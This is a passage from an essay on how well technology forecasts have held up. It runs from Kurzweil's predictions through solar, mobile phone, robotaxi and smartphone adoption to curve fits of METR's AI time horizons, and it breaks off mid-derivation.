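Those collections combine the work of many authors who used different methods. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil derived most of his predictions from one idea, so his record is more relevant to forecasting AI from a trend. He holds that biological evolution, early technology, computers and future AI all follow the same exponential curve. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer in 2019 would roughly match the computing ability of a human brain. He derived predictions about translation, teaching, virtual reality, medicine and war from this growth in computing and from similar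 growth he expected elsewhere.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. A colleague separately organised a second group of volunteers, who also graded them. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the 2020 results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

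Kurzweil rated his own record far higher. He graded 108 of his predictions for 2009 and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, found 89 "entirely correct" and 13 essentially correct. He has also claimed that 127 of a larger set of 147 predictions were correct.

| Predictions for | Graded by | Correct or mostly correct | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% | at most 6% |
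| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second volunteer group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

The drop in accuracy from 2009 to 2019 fits the usual expectation that forecasts become less accurate as they cover a longer period. But the predictions for 2019 were also more radical, so the longer period may not be the only cause.

Part of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and the volunteers' comes from how they counted. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so the passage scored 50% even though its only new claim was wrong. Splitting predictions can also lower a score. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a strict grader counts four errors where Kurzweil might see one.

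Vague wording accounts for more of the gap. The volunteers had to decide how many people must use a device before it is "common", and Kurzweil may have counted a device as common once it was on sale. But wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 94% and 42%. Armstrong calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself, and the judgment about his self-assessment seems right.

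### From computing power to a capability

Kurzweil's predictions about speech and translation were among his better ones for 2019. He expected people to use machine translation in ordinary conversation and to read live captions of speech through glasses. A reader rereading *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 observed that both had become possible only in the previous few years.

Cheaper computing was necessary for this but not sufficient. Translation programs of the 1990s relied on statistics about short sequences of words, and speech recognisers used equally limited statistical models. The same reader doubted that anyone extrapolating from those methods' progress in 1999 would have predicted what people had by 2019. The capability came from neural networks, which learn from examples and kept improving as engineers gave them more data and computing power.

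Kurzweil had predicted this too, and was half right. He expected computers to spend most of their effort on neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by mutation and selection). Neural networks took over these tasks, but genetic algorithms did not. His prediction combined a trend in computing with a guess about which methods would make use of it. The guess was a good one, but he could not have known from transistor prices which of the two methods would succeed.

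Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 an all-enveloping tactile environment would be widely available and fully convincing, so that people far apart could seem to touch each other. Every volunteer who graded this prediction marked it false. More computing power helps to draw a virtual room and to calculate what a hand in it should feel. But virtual touch also requires a device that presses on the skin all over the body and is cheap and comfortable enough to wear, and Kurzweil's trend did not cover such devices.

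The volunteers all agreed on only five of the 105 predictions, and all five were false predictions about virtual presence. Two of the five said that people would use touch technology for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer it to meeting in person. Neither could come true because the technology was not available.

Kurzweil's predictions also failed when he extended them from computing to biology. He expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critic's blog post, compares this with the actual figure of 78.9 years in the United States, where life expectancy had fallen for three years in a row. Faster computers can help researchers find drug candidates, but trials still have to wait for patients to age.

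Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that he predicts the right events but expects them too soon. Some of them believe that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If so, he may always be ten years early, and his predictions for 2019 will come true in 2029. Or everything may take twice as long as he expects, and they will come true in 2039. The record so far fits both possibilities about equally well. It also fits the view that some of his predictions will come true late and others never will.

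Events outside technology can also change when a prediction comes true. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely by 2019. Both predictions were false that year but briefly looked true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What a hit rate can measure

Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, has credited him with 86% accuracy and cited a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. A sceptical blogger graded that list and got 7%. He gave other well-known futurists between 0% and 10% where their claims were precise enough to score, and blamed their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to fields they knew little about. People with deep knowledge of one industry did better, but he had picked these experts from memory, partly because he remembered them as having been right.

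Armstrong judges a similar record more generously. He considers even 30% accuracy far better than chance for Kurzweil's predictions, because most specific claims about technology ten years ahead are false, so a guess would be right less than 50% of the time.

A commenter asked him what the chance rate was, and he had no number. Predictions like these have no obvious chance rate. A program that generated random claims about the future would get almost nothing right, so beating it would show little. A more useful baseline would be what informed people expected at the time, but nobody had asked them.

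Without such a baseline, a hit rate can't measure skill. Suppose one forecaster makes 100 predictions that informed people at the time would have called 80% likely, and 60 come true. Another makes 100 predictions that the same people would have called 10% likely, and 30 come true. The first forecaster has twice the hit rate, but her predictions came true less often than those people would have expected, while the second forecaster's came true three times as often as they would have expected.

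Futurists also rarely state probabilities, so readers can't tell whether an overconfident futurist has real insight. If the second forecaster had given each of her claims 30%, her average Brier score would be 0.21, better than the 0.25 that contemporaries who said 10% would score. If she had presented the same claims as certain, she would score 0.70, much worse than her contemporaries.

The gradings of Kurzweil's predictions don't account for difficulty. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would remain an issue. Armstrong defends it because many people in 1999 expected utopian change, but a forecaster could score very well by making only predictions like this. The blogger who gave Kurzweil 7% gave the economist Bryan Caplan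 100%, and explained that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who made rash ones.

A large number of predictions may also contain less evidence than it seems to. If each pair of $n$ predictions has a correlation of $\rho$, their hit rate is about as informative as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent predictions. With 105 predictions and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about nine. The true correlation among Kurzweil's predictions is unknown, but he derived most of them from one view of technology, and the five failures about virtual presence show how one missing invention can count several times. Collections with many authors suffer less from this. They are not immune, because authors who read the same journals tend to share the same enthusiasms.

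Open Philanthropy had hoped to learn from such collections how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more when making grants, but Muehlhauser mainly found that he could learn little of value from them. The wording was vague, probabilities were missing, and the difficulty of the questions was unknown. He also mentions that the forecasters had little reason to be accurate, since their sponsors seldom planned to check. He doesn't conclude that long-range forecasting is impossible. The foundation kept making its own forecasts, with explicit probabilities, so that it would eventually have a record worth scoring.

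Even a perfect baseline would leave out the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, because an army can suffer as much from failing to foresee a weapon as from expecting one that never arrives. A scorer could instead list the technologies that mattered in 2020 and count how many appeared in forecasts from the 1990s.

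## Forecasts of technologies that came into wide use

Solar panels and mobile phones spread much further than most forecasters expected, while driverless taxis are still far rarer than their developers promised. Such histories can show whether a forecast failed and why. Most of the mistakes below were about how a technology would spread, and fewer were about whether engineers could make it work.

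### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year with several scenarios for the coming decades. A well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra compares the solar capacity the world added each year with the additions projected in the agency's central scenario. Actual additions curve steeply upwards, but Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each edition's projection starts from the latest, higher figure and then holds additions roughly constant.

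*Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* (pv magazine) reports that in 2015 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that yearly solar additions would stay below their 2013 level, about 40 gigawatts (GW), until at least 2035. *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (pv magazine, 2018) reports that the agency still seemed to regard exponential solar growth as impossible in 2018. The world added 150 GW of solar capacity in 2021 (pv magazine, 2022) and 593 GW in 2024.

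The 2024 figure comes from three researchers at LUT University in Finland, who examined every edition from 1993 to 2022 and summarised their results in pv magazine. Even in the scenario with the most solar power, published in 2022, in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, additions peaked at 657 GW a year in 2040. Actual additions nearly reached that rate in 2024, 16 years earlier.

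Koomey infers that the agency's model treats government policy as the main cause of growth. In the 2017 edition, projected additions in 2040 nearly doubled if governments renewed their policies instead of letting them expire, and about doubled again if they adopted more ambitious ones. Falling costs seem to have had little effect in the model. Yet by Koomey's figures, each doubling of cumulative production has cut the cost of solar panels by 20–25%. If the world started with 500 GW of solar and added 100 GW a year for two decades, capacity would reach 2,500 GW, which is 2.3 doublings, and panels would cost 40–50% less. Buyers would be unlikely to keep purchasing the same amount every year as the cost fell that far.

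He also argues that the policy explanation contradicts itself, because if policies caused the past growth, it should have continued under the same policies. He guesses that the model contains arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid can take.

The IEA replies in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, which introduces the 2025 edition, that it presents multiple scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". For most of these years, the central scenario assumed that governments would keep roughly to existing policies, so new policies could explain why actual growth was faster. Hoekstra objects in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) that this explanation would require large unplanned subsidies every year, which governments did not always provide.

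The reply is correct about what a scenario is, but it doesn't explain the whole error. The IEA also publishes renewable energy reports that it calls forecasts. In 2020 it forecast that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity from 2022 to 2026. Two years later it had raised that figure by 76%, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*.

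Readers treat the scenarios as forecasts anyway, and sometimes pick the wrong one. In 2022, pv magazine wrote that the IEA expected additions of 650 GW a year by 2030. That figure almost certainly comes from the net-zero scenario, which works backwards from a climate target. The stated-policies scenario in that year's edition had total capacity reaching about 3,000 GW in 2030, which implies average additions of about 230 GW a year.

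Pielke's *Hits and Misses* uses the LUT data to show that the agency's policy-based scenarios tracked total energy demand well. Its climate-target scenarios had too much nuclear power, so its errors were not all in the same direction.

Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten groups the solar forecasts with United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, as cases where forecasters predicted too early that a trend would flatten. The IEA's 2025 edition projects that solar additions will average 540–650 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That is again close to the current rate. The forecast may be right this time, since growth has to stop eventually, but knowing that in 2015 would not have helped anyone predict when it would stop.

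### Mobile phones

Business writers often repeat a story that the telephone company AT&T paid the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 to forecast how many Americans would have mobile phones in 2000. McKinsey reportedly forecast 900,000, and the actual number was 109 million. This version appears in Tom Farley's history *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (American Heritage, 2025), written in about 2006.

Other accounts disagree about who made the forecast and what it covered. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company history, says the entrepreneur Craig McCaw found the 900,000 figure in 1981 in projections that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The newsletter So What? says McKinsey's figure was for the whole world. AT&T might have filed a number that McKinsey had supplied, which would reconcile the first two accounts, but none of the three quotes a McKinsey document. The figure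 is probably genuine, but its attribution to McKinsey is not firmly established.

A better-documented forecast comes from Motorola, which had built the first hand-held mobile phone. Time's *In 1980 Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* describes a table in the November 1980 issue of *Electronic Business* that gave Motorola's projection for ten large American markets in 2000 as 207,399 phones. It's unclear whether this meant phones sold that year, all phones sold by then, or subscribers. If the ten markets had only a quarter of the country's 109 million users, the projection was still too low by a factor of about 130.

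Farley also gives several later forecasts for the United States.

| Made in | Forecaster | For | Forecast | Actual | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | McKinsey or AT&T | 2000 | 0.9 million | 109 million | 120 |
| 1984 | *Fortune* | End of 1989 | 1 million | 3.5 million | 3.5 |
| 1990 | Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette | 2000 | 56–67 million | 109 million | 1.6–1.9 |
| 1994 | Herschel Shosteck Associates | 2004 | 60–90 million | 182 million | 2.0–3.0 |

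The table makes *Fortune*'s forecast look worse than it was. The original article, *Mobile phones* (Leinster, 1984), forecast nearly a million subscribers by 1990 even on the "unlikely assumption" that prices did not fall. That figure is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess, but others left out the condition when they repeated the forecast.

Farley blames the errors on a persistent belief that ordinary people would not need mobile phones and could not afford them. Time adds that Motorola could not foresee how much mass production would cut prices, or how much competition would follow the court-ordered break-up of AT&T.

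Extrapolating from the number of mobile phone users between 1946 and 1980 would also have been misleading, because that number reflected the supply of radio channels much more than the demand for phones. In 1980, about 120,000 mobile phones were in use across the United States, and at least 25,000 people were on waiting lists, some for as long as ten years. The country had only 54 radio channels for these phones, and New York's 12 channels served 700 customers. Cellular networks relieved the shortage by dividing a city into small cells and reusing the same frequencies in cells that did not touch.

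McCaw profited from the same low forecast. He bought licences in the early 1980s for about $4.50 per resident of the area they covered, and used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend against them. By 1989 his company was paying $350 per resident. AT&T, which had given up its licences in 1984, later bought his company for roughly $12 billion.

### The adoption curve

Adoption often follows a sigmoid. People hear about a product from those who already have it, so a larger number of users brings in new ones faster, until few potential users remain. If $N$ is the number of users, $K$ the ceiling and $r$ the early growth rate, the *logistic* model of adoption is

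$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right).$$

Its solution is the sigmoid formula given earlier, with $r$ as the speed. At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 5%, for example from 42% a year to 40%. A price cut or a recession can easily hide a change that small. Early data therefore give a decent estimate of $r$ and almost no information about $K$.

Mobile phones show how much this matters. Farley reports 2 million American subscribers in 1988 and 16 million in 1993. Each curve in the table passes exactly through both points but has a different ceiling.

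| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate $r$ | Forecast for 2000 | Forecast for 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.47 | 54 million | 59 million |
| 150 million | 0.44 | 107 million | 140 million |
| 300 million | 0.43 | 158 million | 258 million |
| *Actual* | | *109 million* | *182 million* |

Raising the ceiling fivefold changes the growth rate by about 10% and the forecast for 2004 by a factor of more than four. Halfway between the two data points, the highest and lowest curves differ by only about 6%. The middle curve almost exactly matches the actual number for 2000, but a forecaster in 1993 had no way to know which curve to choose. By 2004 the actual number had passed the middle curve's ceiling.

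More data eventually improve a forecast. TFI (1998), an article by a forecasting firm, forecast the number of wireless subscribers from an adoption pattern fitted to about 13 years of data. The United States had more than 60 million subscribers about 15 years after commercial service launched in October 1983, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless, so growth should have started to slow by then if the ceiling was anywhere near 100 million.

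A product's ceiling is harder to set from outside the data than that of an epidemic in a population of known size, because it depends on the product's price and on what people can do with it, and both change while the product spreads. A forecaster could have assumed one mobile phone per adult, for example, but Farley notes that some countries already had more mobile phones than users by about 2006.

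### Self-driving cars

In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals carrying ride-hailing passengers in 2021. In March 2018 Waymo, Google's sister company, announced that it would take up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, and that deliveries to its service would start in 2020. It said the cars could provide a million trips a day. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

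Ford abandoned its effort in 2022 without launching the service. Tesla did not start carrying robotaxi passengers until 2025, in Austin. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By March 2026 it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities with about 3,000 cars, according to *Waymo*, on the Greek news site Liberal.gr. That is about 71,000 rides a day, or 7% of the million a day that Waymo had described eight years earlier.

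Waymo's driverless service has kept growing. On 1 September 2026 it added Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its total to 13 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). State data show a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

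A 2016 forecast that the public would be able to hail a driverless taxi somewhere by 2021 would have been right. Ford was wrong partly because its own system was not good enough, while Musk and Waymo were far off about scale. A single question about when self-driving cars will "arrive" would not distinguish the first public service from widespread use.

The most plausible cause of the delay is the reliability the job demands. A car that can handle 99% of trips still needs a human driver on all of them, because nobody knows in advance which trip will go wrong. Most of the economic value comes only after engineers have dealt with the rare cases, and a good demonstration on ordinary roads is weak evidence of how a car will handle them. Rare cases still cause trouble. Liberal.gr reports that American safety agencies were investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and that San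 Francisco was worried about stalled cars that police or firefighters sometimes had to move.

These promises also came from companies that wanted to attract investors, staff and partners. They are poor evidence of what disinterested experts believed in the 2010s, and scoring the whole field by them would be unfair.

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. If that pace continued, Waymo would match Uber's 2025 rate of about 13.5 billion trips a year in early 2031. This calculation assumes that Waymo's ridership won't level off before it reaches the size of Uber's present business, which the early data can't establish.

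### The smartphone

A smartphone combines a telephone, a pocket computer, a camera, a good screen, a battery that lasts all day and a fast internet connection. It became useful to most people only once all of these were good enough and cheap enough. Forecasters had followed many of the parts separately.

Computing power was the easiest to forecast, since Moore's law had held for decades. Forecasts of mobile service became fairly ambitious in the early 1990s. AT&T (1991) announced a survey in which more than half of American households showed interest in a very small phone that would work almost anywhere, although the question assumed that such services were already widespread. *True Wirelessness* (Bean and Ross 1992), written for the consultancy Arthur D. Little, predicted that personal wireless services would be everywhere in North America and Europe by 2000. This forecast was much more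 accurate than those of 1980, but it gets far less attention.

Mobile data took longer to catch on than its supporters hoped. In 2000, the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* presented the new networks as the next step after the mobile phone and the internet. A year later, the industry was still waiting for growth to take off. An analyst quoted in RCR Wireless' *Waiting for the wireless data ‘hockey stick’* said that applications, phones and networks were too limited for most consumers. He diagnosed the problem well, but his prediction that Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, would change that was less accurate. At the end of 2002, AT&T's wireless business cut its planned launch of third-generation service from 13 cities to four and delayed it to late 2004.

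Some engineers foresaw the combination and built it early. In 1996 Nokia released the Communicator, a mobile phone with a small keyboard, a word processor, a calendar, email and partial access to the internet. It sold poorly in the United States. Farley explains that networks designed for voice limited what it could do. Nokia had the right idea about the product roughly a decade before the other parts were ready, so people could foresee a combination without knowing when it would succeed.

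Even people who worked on early mobile phones found it hard to picture what later ones would be like. John Winward, who installed the telephones for an early cellular system on trains in the late 1960s, told Farley that without lithium-ion batteries and dense circuitry, "no one could really imagine the meaning of the word small."

The uses were harder to foresee than the device. Farley knew the industry's history very well. Shortly before Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, he predicted that by the end of the decade the most important software on mobile phones would be for making calls over the internet. From 2008 Apple let outside developers sell programs for the iPhone, and they produced things that people would not have foreseen from forecasts of subscriber numbers or battery life. Uber, for example, provides 13.5 billion trips a year and depends on customers and drivers carrying internet-connected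 phones that can determine their location.

A forecast of how people will use a technology can also look wrong for decades and then come true. At the 1964 World's Fair, AT&T presented the Picturephone and said that people would communicate through screens. The Economist's *The phone of the future* (2006) called this prediction wrong because video calling was widely available by then and hardly anyone used it. By 2021, video calls were common. AT&T was still wrong about the device, a round black-and-white screen that plugged into the wall.

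### AI's own adoption

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms, about 18% reported using AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. Earlier figures based on a different wording of the question don't belong in the same series, so the record for estimating a trend is very short.

If every firm will eventually use AI, a logistic curve through those two points reaches 92% in July 2036. If the ceiling is 40%, because many small firms never find a use for AI, the curve reaches 40% by then. Sampling error in either survey would widen this range. Knowing more about particular kinds of firm would improve the forecast more than fitting the two numbers better.

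The share of firms is also a crude measure. It gives the same weight to a restaurant that uses a chatbot to write its menu as to a bank that has automated half of its back office. It could approach 100% while most work stayed the same, or remain below 50% while a few large firms changed a great deal.

### How much the famous cases can prove

People remember the 900,000 forecast because it was so bad. The IEA's forecasts of total energy demand were fairly good, and nobody circulates a chart of them. So a collection of famous errors can't show how often forecasters are wrong, or by how much on average.

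Choosing technologies because they came into wide use creates a further bias. Suppose a forecaster expects each of ten new gadgets to reach 10 million users. Nine get no users and the tenth reaches 100 million. Her average forecast was exactly right, but a history of widely used technologies would include only the tenth gadget, so she would appear to have underestimated by a factor of ten. The failures would be forgotten, as the original Picturephone mostly has been. Solar power and mobile phones are therefore weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimate new technology. They are better evidence of how forecasts fail, because forecasters can make mistakes such as extrapolating a shortage or leaving out falling costs whether or not a technology succeeds.

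The same bias affects *Amara's law*, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The saying dates from the 1970s and comes from Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation. The four histories only partly support it.

| Technology | Overestimated in the short run? | Underestimated in the long run? |
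|---|---|---|
| Solar power | No, the IEA's figures were usually too low from the first year | Yes |
| Mobile phones | Yes for the launch date, no for the number of users | Yes |
| Self-driving cars | Yes | Too early to judge |
| Smartphones | Yes, for mobile data around 2000 | Yes, especially their uses |

A 1973 *Popular Science* article said that New York could have a Motorola cellular system by 1976 if the FCC approved. The FCC took years to do so, and New York's first system was operating only by 1984. That year, *Fortune* underestimated how many users there would be five years later. These short-run forecasts were too optimistic about when service would start and too pessimistic about how quickly people would sign up.

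Amara's law fits the smartphone well, and it may turn out to fit self-driving cars. But it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts. Someone who believed in the law in 2019 had reason to doubt Musk's date, but couldn't have used it to work out whether to expect a million robotaxis in 2025, in 2035 or never.

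## Curves fitted to one measure of AI capability

METR's record of what AI systems can do goes back to 2019 and has become the usual starting point for arguments about whether progress will stay exponential. Some forecasters extend a straight line through the data, and others fit a sigmoid to the same points. Prominent forecasts of both kinds have since turned out to be too low.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

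METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. Easy tasks include looking up a fact, and harder ones include training a classifier or debugging a complex system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The current suite has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid timing.

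An AI system then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to that system's successes and failures:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side, the log-odds, is zero when success and failure are equally likely. Setting it to zero gives the 50% time horizon,

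$$h = 2^{\alpha/\beta}.$$

Suppose a system has a time horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.4. Halving the length of a task adds 0.4 to the log-odds of success, and doubling it subtracts 0.4, so the system succeeds at 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which takes about three and a half halvings to reach. The 80% time horizon is therefore about 65 minutes.

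The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first version of the suite. METR reports that, on tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what makes a task hard for an AI is evidently unrelated to its length.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

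### The series so far

The table lists some of the best models of their time. The values are rounded and come from two versions of the suite, so small differences between values mean little.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
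| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The time horizon doubled about every 7.1 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and about every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and said that the trend might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January and put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

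A single exponential therefore fits the record less well than it appears to on the chart. Ge and colleagues quote an $R^2$ of 0.98 for METR's original line, but almost any steadily rising series gives a high $R^2$ when it spans several orders of magnitude. A forecaster still has to decide whether there was a structural break in 2024, and if so whether the faster rate will last. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies spend their computing budgets.

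The seven-month doubling time has already proved too slow over one short period. Starting from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes, it gives about five hours ten months later, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours. A four-month doubling time comes much closer, at about ten hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within a month of making her forecasts for the year, she thought her predictions about software engineering were much too conservative.

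### Errors in the measurements

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too steep. The mistake had made the curves too flat. When a model solves most of the tasks, a curve that is too flat crosses 50% at too long a task length, so the correction affected the newest models most. It reduced their time horizons by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

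That is a small change on a chart with a logarithmic scale, but it matters more over ten years. METR calculated the 89-day doubling time before the correction. If the correction took 20% off the newest horizon in a two-year record and nothing off the oldest, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93, and the forecast growth over the next ten years would fall by a factor of three.

A larger problem is that the suite is nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR's January release raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For example, a system with a $\beta$ of 0.4 has a time horizon of about 23 hours if it succeeds at 55% of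 16-hour tasks, and about 32 hours if it succeeds at 60%. With 31 long tasks, that difference in success rate amounts to one or two tasks.

The human timings are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler redid METR's analysis, treating the task lengths as uncertain. The new analysis has had little outside scrutiny, and AI wrote practically all of its code. The blogger found that a plausible systematic error in the timings could raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, and that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

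The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would cause such an error. If they were twice as fast as those who did the short tasks, the true growth since GPT-4 would include one more doubling, and the doubling time would be 4.1 months instead of 4.7.

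METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, although the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

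Even a perfect measurement would apply only to tasks like METR's. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines time horizons in other domains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed only 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

### Ten years of doubling

The table shows how a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow at four doubling times, with 2,000 hours as a working year.

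| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Time horizon in February 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 145,000-fold | 870 working years |
| 131 days | 250-million-fold | 1.5 million working years |
| 4 months | 1.1-billion-fold | 6.4 million working years |
| 89 days | 2.3-trillion-fold | 14 billion working years |

The four rates come from overlapping parts of one record, and the forecasts differ by a factor of about 16 million. Better data on past models would reduce the spread only slightly, because most of the spread comes from the choice of period.

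The unit can also cause confusion in forecasts for years well before 2036. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, extends the trend and arrives at 2028 for tasks that take a week, 2029 for those that take a month and 2031 for those that take a year. Those dates fit a seven-month doubling time, starting from 12-hour tasks, if a week is 168 hours. METR counts working time, and with a 40-hour week the same trend reaches week-long tasks in early 2027, month-long tasks in spring 2028 and year-long tasks in mid-2030.

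A task of 870 working years is hard to define. A career lasts about 80,000 working hours, and the seven-month trend passes that length in mid-2033. Any longer task needs a team, and one of 870 working years would keep 200 people busy for more than four years. How long a team takes depends on how well it divides the work, so "human time" no longer has one clear value. METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, because it regards a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

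Nobody could measure such a horizon either, because four successful human attempts at a single one-year task would cost four years of professional pay, and a suite needs dozens of tasks of each length.

The forecast makes more sense as a claim about reliability on shorter tasks. If $\beta$ stayed at 0.4, a system with a time horizon of 870 working years would succeed at about 99.5% of software tasks that take a person a month. That would be an enormous change, and people could check it in 2036. But the figure depends on the far end of a fitted curve, where METR has little confidence in its data. METR doesn't report 99% time horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

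### A sigmoid through the same points

In a February 2026 Wharton paper, Ge and colleagues fit a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, where a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling, falls on 6 June 2025. Models released around that date had time horizons of roughly two hours, so the curve cannot rise much above four hours.

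The paper's second model has two parts, one for the *base* model and one for *reasoning*, meaning the training that teaches a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first model trained this way. In the paper's notation,

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the release date, $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids, and $r$ counts only for models that use reasoning. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account base models were already levelling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the overall curve rising for a while.

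The two parts multiply because reasoning makes a strong base model much more useful but does little for a weak one. Ge and colleagues consider this realistic but admit it needs much more validation.

Their theorem concerns a simpler product of $k$ sigmoids, whose inflection points lie a distance $\alpha$ apart (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with METR's):

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-i\alpha)}}.$$

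Before the first inflection point every component grows like $e^x$, so the product grows like $e^{kx}$. Each component stops contributing once it has passed its own inflection point. Between the first and the last, the product is roughly

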